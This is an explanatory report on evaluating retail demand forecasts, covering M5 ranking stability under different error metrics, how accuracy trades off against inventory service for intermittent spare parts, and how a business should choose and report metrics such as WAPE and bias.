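Researchers divided the 30,490 product-store series into two halves, added up the sales in each half to the higher levels of aggregation, and ranked the leading teams on each half. They did this for 76 splits and averaged the correlations between the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. If five teams finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on one half and B, D, A, E, C on the other, the correlation is 0.30. If the order on the other half is B, A, D, C, E,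 it is 0.80.

| Score | Rank stability, top 5 teams | Rank stability, top 50 teams |
|---|---|---|
| WAPE | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| sMAPE | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| MASE | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| RMSSE | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| sMAPE with M5 weights | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Mean absolute error with M5 weights | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| MASE with M5 weights | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| WRMSSE | 0.29 | 0.56 |

The figures for WAPE, sMAPE, MASE and RMSSE without M5 weights are averaged across the series within each level, then equally across the 12 levels. The WAPE figures are therefore averages of per-series WAPEs, not pooled WAPE.

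The official score was the least stable for the top five teams, at 0.29. The order of the prizes could easily have been different with another sample of similar products. The gaps were also small, with the third, fourth and fifth teams all scoring 0.536 to three decimals.

But the test puts WRMSSE at a disadvantage compared with the other scores. The 50 teams were the best by WRMSSE, so their WRMSSE scores were close together and small differences could reorder them. Among all 5,507 teams, many of which did worse than repeating the previous day's sales, the ranking would almost certainly look more stable. A ranking using half the products is also less reliable than one using all of them.

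Other features of the test make every score look better. Both halves cover the same 28 days, so a holiday that one method happened to forecast well would help it in both. If Hewamalage and colleagues assigned series to halves at random, nearly every product also appeared in both halves, sold at different stores.

### Revenue weights, scaling and aggregation

Hewamalage and colleagues compared the scores to find out why stability was low. Adding the M5 revenue weights, which they call price weights, halved the stability of RMSSE for the top five teams, from 0.58 to 0.29. The weights make the ranking depend more on a few high-revenue series, and so on less evidence. For mean absolute error, the weights reduced stability only among the top five teams and slightly increased it among the top 10, 20 or 50, although Hewamalage and colleagues write that the weights reduced the stability of every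 measure they tested.

For the top 50 teams, MASE, which takes its divisor from past sales, had a stability of 0.70, compared with 0.88 for WAPE. Hewamalage and colleagues suspect that the weaknesses of historical divisors described earlier explain the difference, though they add that the result may be particular to M5.

Their figures for separate levels suggest a simpler explanation. WAPE may be more stable largely because it gives the totals less influence. At each of the 12 levels, the stabilities of MASE and WAPE differ by 0.03 or less, and the large difference appears only when the levels are combined. WAPE is a few percent for large totals but can exceed 100% for slow products, so when the levels are averaged with equal weight, differences at the product levels dominate. Rankings are also most stable at those levels. With MASE, errors at the top and bottom levels are more similar in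 size, so the less stable upper levels count for more.

The table below gives some results by level for the top 50 teams. The last two columns compare the rankings for the first and last 14 days of the test.

| Level | WRMSSE, halves of the products | WAPE, halves of the products | WRMSSE, two fortnights | WAPE, two fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company total | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Department | 0.60 | 0.86 | −0.13 | 0.64 |
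| Store and department | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Product | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.77 | −0.02 |
| Product and store | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| All levels | 0.56 | 0.88 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

When the products were split into halves, team rankings on the two halves agreed most closely at the three product levels. Rankings by WRMSSE across all levels together were less stable than those at any single level, which Hewamalage and colleagues attribute to disagreement between levels. The runner-up, for example, ranked first at four of the upper levels but near the bottom of the top 50 at the product levels. A small change in such a team's lead at the upper levels can move it many places in the overall ranking.

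For total sales over the whole 28 days, rank stability fell to 0.66. Each team then has only one forecast to compare with one sales figure, and WAPE is the aggregate percentage error. Absolute, squared and scaled errors all rank the teams the same way, so switching between them would not have made the ranking more stable.

When Hewamalage and colleagues instead averaged all 42,840 series equally, WAPE, sMAPE, MASE and RMSSE all had stabilities of at least 0.96. But equal averaging gives the company total almost no influence, so they tried a compromise that combined only the top and bottom levels. Stability stayed close to its maximum when the company total had up to about 5% of the weight for the top 50 teams, or up to about 18% for the top 10. Even at 5%, the total counts roughly 1,500 times as much as an average product-store series. The ranking can therefore stay stable when totals get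 some extra weight, although these thresholds come from the same competition and might differ elsewhere.

### Would another month have given the same ranking?

The top 50 teams' WRMSSE rankings in the first and last fortnights had a correlation of −0.14. Across all nine scores, the correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.10, with WAPE's at −0.07. WAPE was therefore stable across products but not over time.

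WAPE was unstable even at the product level, where sMAPE had a correlation of 0.85. This is probably because a few products with tiny sales can dominate an average of WAPEs, and those products change from one fortnight to the next.

The correlation of −0.14 is good evidence that two weeks is too short to rank these teams, but weak evidence that the ranking reversed. Hewamalage and colleagues interpret it as a sign that teams that did better in the first half did worse in the second. However, for 50 unrelated methods, chance alone often produces correlations between −0.28 and 0.28. Looking only at the top 50 also lowers the correlation, because a team with a weak first fortnight needed a strong second one to get in. The researchers acknowledge that the second fortnight required forecasts further ahead, which may suit different methods.

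Ma and Fildes provide better evidence because they used five test periods of 28 days each. They reran the winner's code and compared it with simpler models, all made of boosted trees. The recursive model forecasts one day and uses that forecast as an input for the next, while the direct model uses no recent sales. Both forecast the sales of each product in each store and add up the forecasts. The store-department model forecasts total sales for each of 70 store-department pairs and splits each total among products according to their recent sales.

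| Test period in 2016 | Winner's method | Recursive model | Direct model | Store-department model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–28 February | 0.617 | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| 29 February–27 March | 0.632 | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.631 |
| 28 March–24 April | 0.518 | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.509 |
| 25 April–22 May (public leaderboard) | 0.634 | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.576 |
| 23 May–19 June (final ranking) | 0.518 | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.567 |
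| Average | 0.584 | 0.612 | 0.608 | 0.563 |

The store-department model had a lower WRMSSE than the winner's method in every period except the final one, which decided the prizes, though the differences in March and April were small. The recursive and direct models did about equally well on average, but a team that chose between them by the public leaderboard would have picked the one that did worse in the final period. The fourth-placed team, which used a variant of the direct model, scored 0.613 in the leaderboard period and was surprised to do so well in the final period, where it scored 0.535.

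Almost all of this variation came from the totals. For product-store series, the recursive model's score varied little, and it beat the direct model every time. For the company total, its score ranged from 0.213 to 0.589.

Ma and Fildes attribute this to forecast errors that are correlated across products. The expected squared error of a total is the sum of the products' expected squared errors plus twice the sum of the covariances between their errors. Models trained on product-store series minimise only the first of these sums. Ma and Fildes found that the recursive model had the lowest correlations between products' errors in the leaderboard period, but the highest at the upper levels in the final period.

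They call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery" and recommend several successive test periods. The next contest in the series did something similar, evaluating live forecasts for 100 traded assets over multiple periods (*The M6 forecasting competition*).

Contest rules can also encourage risky forecasts. Kolassa points out that a team gains little from moving from 50th to 20th place, so it may prefer a method whose results vary more but could put it in the top 10. Many teams also had trouble picking their best submission. With the submissions they selected, 415 teams (7.5%) beat the best benchmark, but 672 would have done so if each had picked its most accurate one.

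### Multiplying forecasts by a constant

The second- and fifth-placed teams scaled their forecasts up or down after producing them. Anderer, who came second, summed his forecasts to the top five levels, compared them with a neural network's forecasts for those levels, and adjusted his own day by day. Alan Lahoud, who came fifth, scaled his so that average forecast sales in each department of each store matched the average of the previous 28 days.

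Makridakis and colleagues count such adjustments among the competition's useful lessons but say their value needs more study. Ma and Fildes are more doubtful. They found that the type of neural network Anderer used was less accurate at the upper levels than the simple direct model in both the leaderboard and final periods. In the final period, scaling forecasts towards the network's would have made the recursive model's totals more accurate and the direct model's less accurate.

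In the experiment that found a best multiplier of zero under sMAPE, Hewamalage and colleagues also multiplied each team's forecasts by the number that would have scored best in hindsight, then correlated the new ranking with the original. Under WRMSSE, the correlation was 0.98 for product-store series but only 0.62 for the company total. Under mean absolute error, it was 0.91 for product-store series and 0.55 for the company total.

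Multiplying every forecast by the same constant matters more for totals because it corrects a bias that all products share, and that bias barely affects the error for a single slow-selling product. For sales summed over all products and all 28 days, the right constant reduces any method's percentage error to zero, unless its forecasts are all zero. Teams couldn't know that constant in advance, but a lucky guess would have helped them most at the levels that decided the competition.

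### A stable score can still be a bad one

Hewamalage and colleagues stress that stability is needed but not enough, since ranking methods alphabetically would be perfectly stable. In their own results for product-store series, sMAPE had the highest stability of any score, 1.00, yet it was the score that every team could improve by forecasting zero. A score that consistently favours low forecasts will produce stable rankings because of that bias.

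Instability at the upper levels isn't a reason to ignore them. A retailer that plans transport and staff from store totals needs accurate forecasts of those totals, even if one month of data isn't enough to tell reliably which method forecasts them best. Testing over more months is a better remedy than dropping the totals. Without them, the ranking would be clearer but wouldn't measure how well each method forecasts store totals.

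*Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) leaves out individual products because their daily sales are so sparse, and tests ways of combining the published M5 forecasts on levels 1 to 9 only. It uses the first 21 days of the test period to set the weights and the last seven to compare methods. Its ensemble did better than the alternatives, but the improvement was small and was measured over a single week at the levels whose rankings change most, so the evidence for it is thin.

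Rescoring the same entries also can't show how teams would have forecast under a different score. Across the top 50 teams, the WRMSSE ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by MASE using the same weights, 0.73 with unweighted RMSSE, and 0.54 with WAPE. Replacing squared errors with absolute ones therefore seems to have changed the ranking little. But these teams had spent up to four months trying to minimise WRMSSE. If the organisers had announced absolute errors, many teams would have trained their models to forecast medians, and some entries would have been full of zeros.

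### Which findings are likely to hold?

Hewamalage and colleagues expect broad conclusions, such as the effectiveness of decision trees, to hold even though the exact order of teams may not. The other evidence supports this. All of the top 50 teams beat the best benchmark by more than 14%, and most of those that described their methods used boosted trees. In Ma and Fildes's experiments, tree models beat regressions fitted separately to each product-store series by about 6% to 12% at the product-store level in all five periods. Kolassa agrees that overfitting alone can't explain the consistently strong results of boosted trees.

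He is less impressed by machine learning in general, since 92.5% of teams failed to beat exponential smoothing. He concedes that some may have lost interest after a first attempt, but the result still suggests that a quickly assembled machine-learning system isn't enough. In *Reply to the Commentaries*, a response to comments on a related article about human expertise, Makridakis and Spiliotos (2021) agreed with the feedback and clarified some of their conclusions about machine learning.

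Kolassa suspects that exponential smoothing did well partly because Walmart keeps prices steadily low and runs few promotions. At a retailer that relies on promotions, methods that can use information about them should have a larger advantage. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (Theodorou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares the M5 series with those of the grocery retailer Corporación Favorita and a large Greek supermarket chain, and reports only minor differences. This makes the M5 results more likely to apply to other grocers, but Kolassa could still be right, because series with similar overall patterns can differ in how much of their variation a promotion calendar would explain.

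## Which metric should a business report, and does the choice change its decisions?

The choice of metric matters little when a company compares similar methods on products that sell steadily, but a lot for slow sellers, especially when the forecasts determine how much stock to hold. In a 2026 test on spare parts, the methods with the lowest errors tended to lead to the fewest filled orders. A company should therefore pick a metric for each decision, and publish a WAPE only with the details needed to interpret it.

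### When the choice matters little

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022) compares how percentage, relative and scaled error measures rank forecasting methods across a large set of series. The rankings differed only slightly, especially between measures of the same type.

Some of this agreement arises because the comparison uses average ranks. On any one series, WAPE, MASE and the relative mean absolute error rank the methods identically, since each divides a method's mean absolute error by a number that is the same for every method.

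The result probably doesn't apply to slow sellers. MAPE is undefined in periods without sales, so a study that compares percentage measures with other measures is unlikely to have used many intermittent series.

Metrics can agree on intermittent series too, if the methods are designed to forecast the same statistic. On 4,000 M5 product-store series, Li and colleagues compared three versions of boosted trees with a small neural network. The three tree models had WAPEs of 69.5% to 69.6% and root mean squared errors of 1.88, while the network did worse on both, at 72.7% and 2.01. All three tree models were trained on squared error, so their training did not push them toward forecasting the median.

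Other researchers change the model to suit the metric. *Switch-Hurdle* (Muşat and Căbuz, 2026) presents a neural network for the Romanian online retailer eMAG and also tests it on M5. It reports WRMSSE for a version trained to predict a whole distribution, and MASE for a version trained on absolute error. A company whose forecasters optimise for its chosen metric will likewise get different forecasts depending on the metric, and comparing finished forecasts can't show this effect.

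### More accurate forecasts, fewer complete orders

In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) tested 38 forecasting methods on the records of a company that supplies spare parts under contract. Customers often order several parts at once, and an order counts as filled only if every part is available. The main dataset covers 4,021 parts over 81 months, and about 70% of the monthly figures are zero.

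For each part, the researchers turned the forecast into a target stock level $S$:

$$S=7\hat\mu+z\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{7}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is forecast demand per month and $\hat\sigma$ is the method's own estimate of the uncertainty. The 7 is six months for delivery plus one month between orders. The safety factor $z$ was the same for every method. The simulation began with full stock, replayed 20,330 real orders, and reordered up to the target every month.

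Chin and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the forecast error for each part's total demand over six months by the error of a simple average of recent demand, then averaging the ratios. The table shows some of the methods. TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai are pretrained models, and ADIDA adds up demand over longer periods before forecasting it.

| Method | Error score | Orders filled | Stock held, relative to the naive forecast |
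|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt-small | 0.90 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 1.04 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Naive | 1.15 | 63% | 1.00 |
| Moirai | 3.32 | 72% | 1.38 |
| Croston's method | 3.38 | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA | 3.55 | 91% | 1.49 |

Across all 38 methods, the rankings by accuracy and by orders filled had a correlation of −0.56 (95% confidence interval −0.78 to −0.26). Bias seems to be the main reason. In a sample of 500 parts, Croston's method forecast an average of 8.9 units too many per part over a year, and TimesFM forecast 8.3 too few. Absolute error rewards low forecasts for parts that rarely sell, but low forecasts also lead to low stock targets.

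WAPE would not have avoided the problem. Chin and colleagues also computed a pooled version of their score, which divides all the absolute errors by one common number and therefore ranks methods in the same order as pooled WAPE. TimesFM ranked first on this version, although it filled only 54% of orders.

They then multiplied TimesFM's forecasts for the 500 parts by different constants. Multiplying by 0.75 gave the lowest error, but the company would have fully met demand in only 58.5% of the periods with any demand, compared with 63.6% using the original forecasts. Multiplying by about 1.39 removed most of the bias and raised that share to 67.7%, with 76% more stock.

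These results don't mean that a company should choose the least accurate method. A company can fill more orders by holding more stock, and the simulation's service score ignores the cost of that stock. Service at a given stock level also depends on more than accuracy. Moirai and Croston's method had similar errors and similar total stock, but Croston's method filled far more orders.

Using the same safety factor for every method also puts those that forecast low at a disadvantage, since a planner could choose a higher factor for them. When Chin and colleagues gave each method the factor that minimised its costs, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. With the factor that maximised each method's service, the correlation was −0.38. Even at the highest factor tested, stock set using TimesFM or the weighted moving average filled no more than 63% of orders,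 compared with 97% or 98% for the methods that forecast high.

The pattern also changed between datasets. The public ones have no record of which parts customers ordered together, so the researchers measured how often each item's demand was met in full:

| Dataset | Correlation between accuracy and service rankings |
|---|---|
| Spare parts company | −0.58 |
| RAF spare parts (500 series) | −0.17 |
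| M5 products, by month (250 series) | +0.36 |

More accurate methods therefore tended to give better service on M5, but only about 5% of the monthly figures in that test were zero. By contrast, *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2022) classifies about 90% of M5's daily product-store series as intermittent or "lumpy" (intermittent with very uneven quantities). Zeros alone don't explain the results, though, because the RAF data have even more zeros than the company's data but a weaker negative correlation.

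Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, ran stock simulations on M5 data and found that accuracy mattered more when holding a unit in stock cost at least as much as losing a sale. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best choice, particularly for intermittent products and short delivery times.

This line of research is older than M5. *The inventory performance of forecasting methods* (Petropoulos, Wang and Disney, 2019) criticised forecasting contests for measuring only accuracy and bias, and tested stock performance using monthly series from the M3 competition. *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning* (Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow, 2019) proposed fitting models directly to stock objectives.

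### What recent work reports

WAPE is often the main metric in recent sales forecasting research. Li and colleagues chose it over MAPE because M5 has many zeros, Muşat and Căbuz use it for eMAG's own data, and *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) uses a WAPE pooled over all products, stores and periods.

Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues (2025), in *Automobile demand forecasting*, report several error measures for a German premium carmaker. They use RMSSE to compare methods within a hierarchy level and WAPE to compare levels, because managers can read WAPE as a percentage of sales. They add a signed bias figure, since WAPE doesn't show whether the factory would build too many cars or too few. They leave out M5's revenue weights because production planning depends on the number of cars.

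They compute WAPE for each series before summarising across series. This suits their data, which contain no intermittent series even for single car types in single markets, but it would be riskier for products that sometimes sell nothing. They calculate bias as actual minus forecast orders, so a positive figure means the forecast was too low. A report should state the sign convention next to any bias figure.

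WAPE and bias can seem contradictory when reported together. For a product with Poisson sales averaging 0.5 units a day, the forecast with the lowest WAPE is zero, and its bias is −100%. Davydenko and Goodwin (2021), in *Assessing point forecast bias across multiple time series*, argue that when sales are skewed and accuracy is measured by absolute error, bias should also be measured relative to the median. The zero forecast is unbiased by that standard. This makes the two measures consistent, but it doesn't help a finance department that adds up the forecasts. If the company needs totals, it should keep the ordinary bias figure and change the accuracy metric to squared error.

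### Adding bias to the score

The VN1 forecasting competition in autumn 2024 combined accuracy and bias in one score. Entrants forecast 13 weeks of sales for 15,053 products from 46 online retailers, according to *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*. In the 13 weeks of sales that the organisers released for validation, at least half of the weekly figures were zero. Scoring code in a post by an entrant, Moudiki (2024), in *VN1 forecasting challenge*, adds the absolute value of the total error to the sum of the absolute errors:

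$$\text{VN1 score}=\frac{\sum|f_{it}-y_{it}|+\left|\sum(f_{it}-y_{it})\right|}{\sum y_{it}}$$

This is WAPE plus the aggregate percentage error. *VN1 Forecasting Competition*, a page by the forecasting software company Nixtla, also describes the contest as judging accuracy and bias, and gives the winning score as 0.4637. The total error can't exceed the sum of the absolute errors, so the score only places the winner's WAPE between 23% and 46%.

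The extra term doubles the score of an all-zero forecast from 100% to 200%, which makes it a much less attractive entry. But it penalises only bias in the grand total. Suppose a retailer has 500 products that sell 0.1 units a day and 500 that sell 5, all with Poisson sales. Over a long test, three sets of forecasts would score as follows:

| Daily forecast (slow, fast products) | WAPE | Bias of the total | VN1 score | Bias for slow products |
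|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 5 (true means) | 38.0% | 0% | 38.0% | 0% |
| 0 and 5 | 36.4% | −2.0% | 38.3% | −100% |
| 0 and 5.1 | 36.8% | 0% | 36.8% | −100% |

The second set scores best on WAPE alone. On the VN1 score, the third set is best, and the true means are slightly ahead of the second set. The third set corrects the total by raising forecasts for the fast sellers, where an extra unit adds only 0.23 units of expected absolute error, compared with 0.81 for the slow sellers. Half of the products still have a forecast of zero, which would show up if the bias were summed separately for slow and fast products.

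### Training on totals

Google recommends a similar correction during training. Google Cloud's *Reduce forecasting bias with hierarchical aggregation* explains that forecasts judged by WAPE for each product, store and day often come out too low when added up. Its forecasting service can therefore include errors on totals in the loss, the quantity that a model minimises during training:

$$\text{loss}=L_{\text{single}}+a\,L_{\text{group totals}}+b\,L_{\text{time totals}}+c\,L_{\text{group and time totals}}$$

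The first term covers the individual forecasts. The other terms cover totals over products for each day, totals over days for each product, and totals over both. Google Cloud suggests starting with one type of total at a weight of 10, then halving or doubling the weight depending on the results.

In the earlier example of 1,000 slow products, a model trained on absolute error alone would forecast zero for each. Even a small weight on the error in the daily total would rule out those zeros, because together they are 500 units too low.

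Training on squared error would also remove the incentive to forecast zero, without any extra loss terms. Adding a loss on totals can still help such a model, because it penalises the correlated errors that Ma and Fildes blamed for the unstable M5 totals.

Like the VN1 score, a loss on the grand total lets the model assign the missing units to the wrong products. Google's service can limit this problem by using separate totals for groups such as regions or categories. But it supports only one level of grouping at a time, and Google Cloud recommends at most 100 groups. A company that acts on both regional and category totals has to choose one or combine the two into smaller groups.

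### Matching the metric to the decision

Budgets, purchasing volumes and transport plans use summed forecasts, so they need means. Stock decisions need a quantile, and which one depends on the cost of running out relative to the cost of holding stock. The VN2 competition, a successor to VN1, scored entrants directly on these costs. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the winning entry. Each week, entrants ordered stock for 599 store-product pairs, and 43% of the past weekly sales figures were zero. Each lost sale cost 1.0, and each unit left at the end of a week cost 0.2.

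In the simplest version of this problem, with one order and one selling period, the best stock level is the quantile at

$$\frac{1.0}{1.0+0.2}=83\%$$

The forecast period matters as much as the quantile. Suppose a store's daily sales of a product follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5 units, and each order must cover three weeks. Mean sales over the three weeks are 10.5 units, and the 83% quantile is 14. Adding up 21 daily 83% quantiles would give 21 units, while adding up the daily forecasts that minimise WAPE would give zero. The store should therefore forecast and score three-week sales, even if it records sales daily.

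| Decision | Forecast to ask for | How to score it | Level and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Mean | Squared error, plus signed percentage error | Company or category, by month or quarter |
| Regular transport volume | Mean | Squared error, plus signed percentage error | Depot or store, by delivery day |
| Stock in a store | Quantile set by costs | Pinball loss or simulated cost | Product and store, over the time an order must cover |
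| Stock in a central warehouse | Quantile of the stores' combined demand | Pinball loss or simulated cost | Product, over the supplier's delivery time plus the gap between orders |

A simulated cost reflects stocking decisions more closely than pinball loss does, because it can include pack sizes, delivery times and stock already on the way. It also depends on more assumptions, and a company that misjudges the cost of a lost sale may choose the wrong forecasting method. Running the simulation with several plausible values for that cost would show whether the choice changes.

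Pricing decisions need a different test, because a model can forecast sales well at current prices and still be wrong about how customers would react to a discount. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* scores the predicted response to a price change separately. It applies the predicted percentage change to true sales, so that errors in the sales forecast can't offset errors in the predicted response.

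### What to report with a WAPE

A WAPE is hard to interpret without its hierarchy level and period. The business should also state whether it divided total absolute error by total sales or averaged the WAPEs of separate series.

The report should state how many of the sales figures were zero and whether the calculation includes them. *Phorecaster365* recommends identifying results with an undefined divisor instead of quietly replacing the zero with an arbitrary constant. It also points out that errors from successful forecasting runs don't cover everything planners experience. If the system produced no forecast for 5% of products, the report should say so, because those products may be the hardest to forecast. Chin and colleagues logged such failures and did not replace the missing forecasts with a simple benchmark.

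A business should report signed bias alongside WAPE, both in total and for separate groups and horizons, because biases in opposite directions cancel in the total. A simple benchmark is just as important. In Muşat and Căbuz's sample of eMAG products, the naive forecast had a WAPE of 111%, two versions of a standard statistical model had 102% and 98%, and Croston's method had 93%. Forecasting zero for everything would have scored 100%, better than two of the four methods. Without that comparison, 93% looks very poor and the improvement from 111% looks larger than it is.

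Finally, because the lowest achievable WAPE depends on the sales rate, the report should separate slow and fast sellers by their forecasts, as Tichy and colleagues do. For the retailer with 500 slow and 500 fast products, a short report on the true means could read:

> WAPE by product and day, pooled over 28 days, was 38%, including the 46% of product-days with zero sales. Using the previous day's sales as the forecast gave a WAPE of 52%. WAPE was 181% for products with forecasts below 1 unit a day and 35% for other products. Bias, measured as forecast minus sales, was 0% overall and in both groups.

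The second set of forecasts in the VN1 example would have a better headline figure, 36%, but the report would show a bias of −100% for the slow sellers.

### Percentages for large totals

Companies can keep using percentage errors on large totals. If a region sells 10,000 units a month, an error of 5% means 500 units, which a manager can convert into lorry loads or revenue.

The incentive to forecast low is also weak when a total is large and fairly predictable. The company should report the percentage with its sign and over several periods, since one good month may be luck. The divisor should be large in every reported period, which may rule out a seasonal category in its quiet months.
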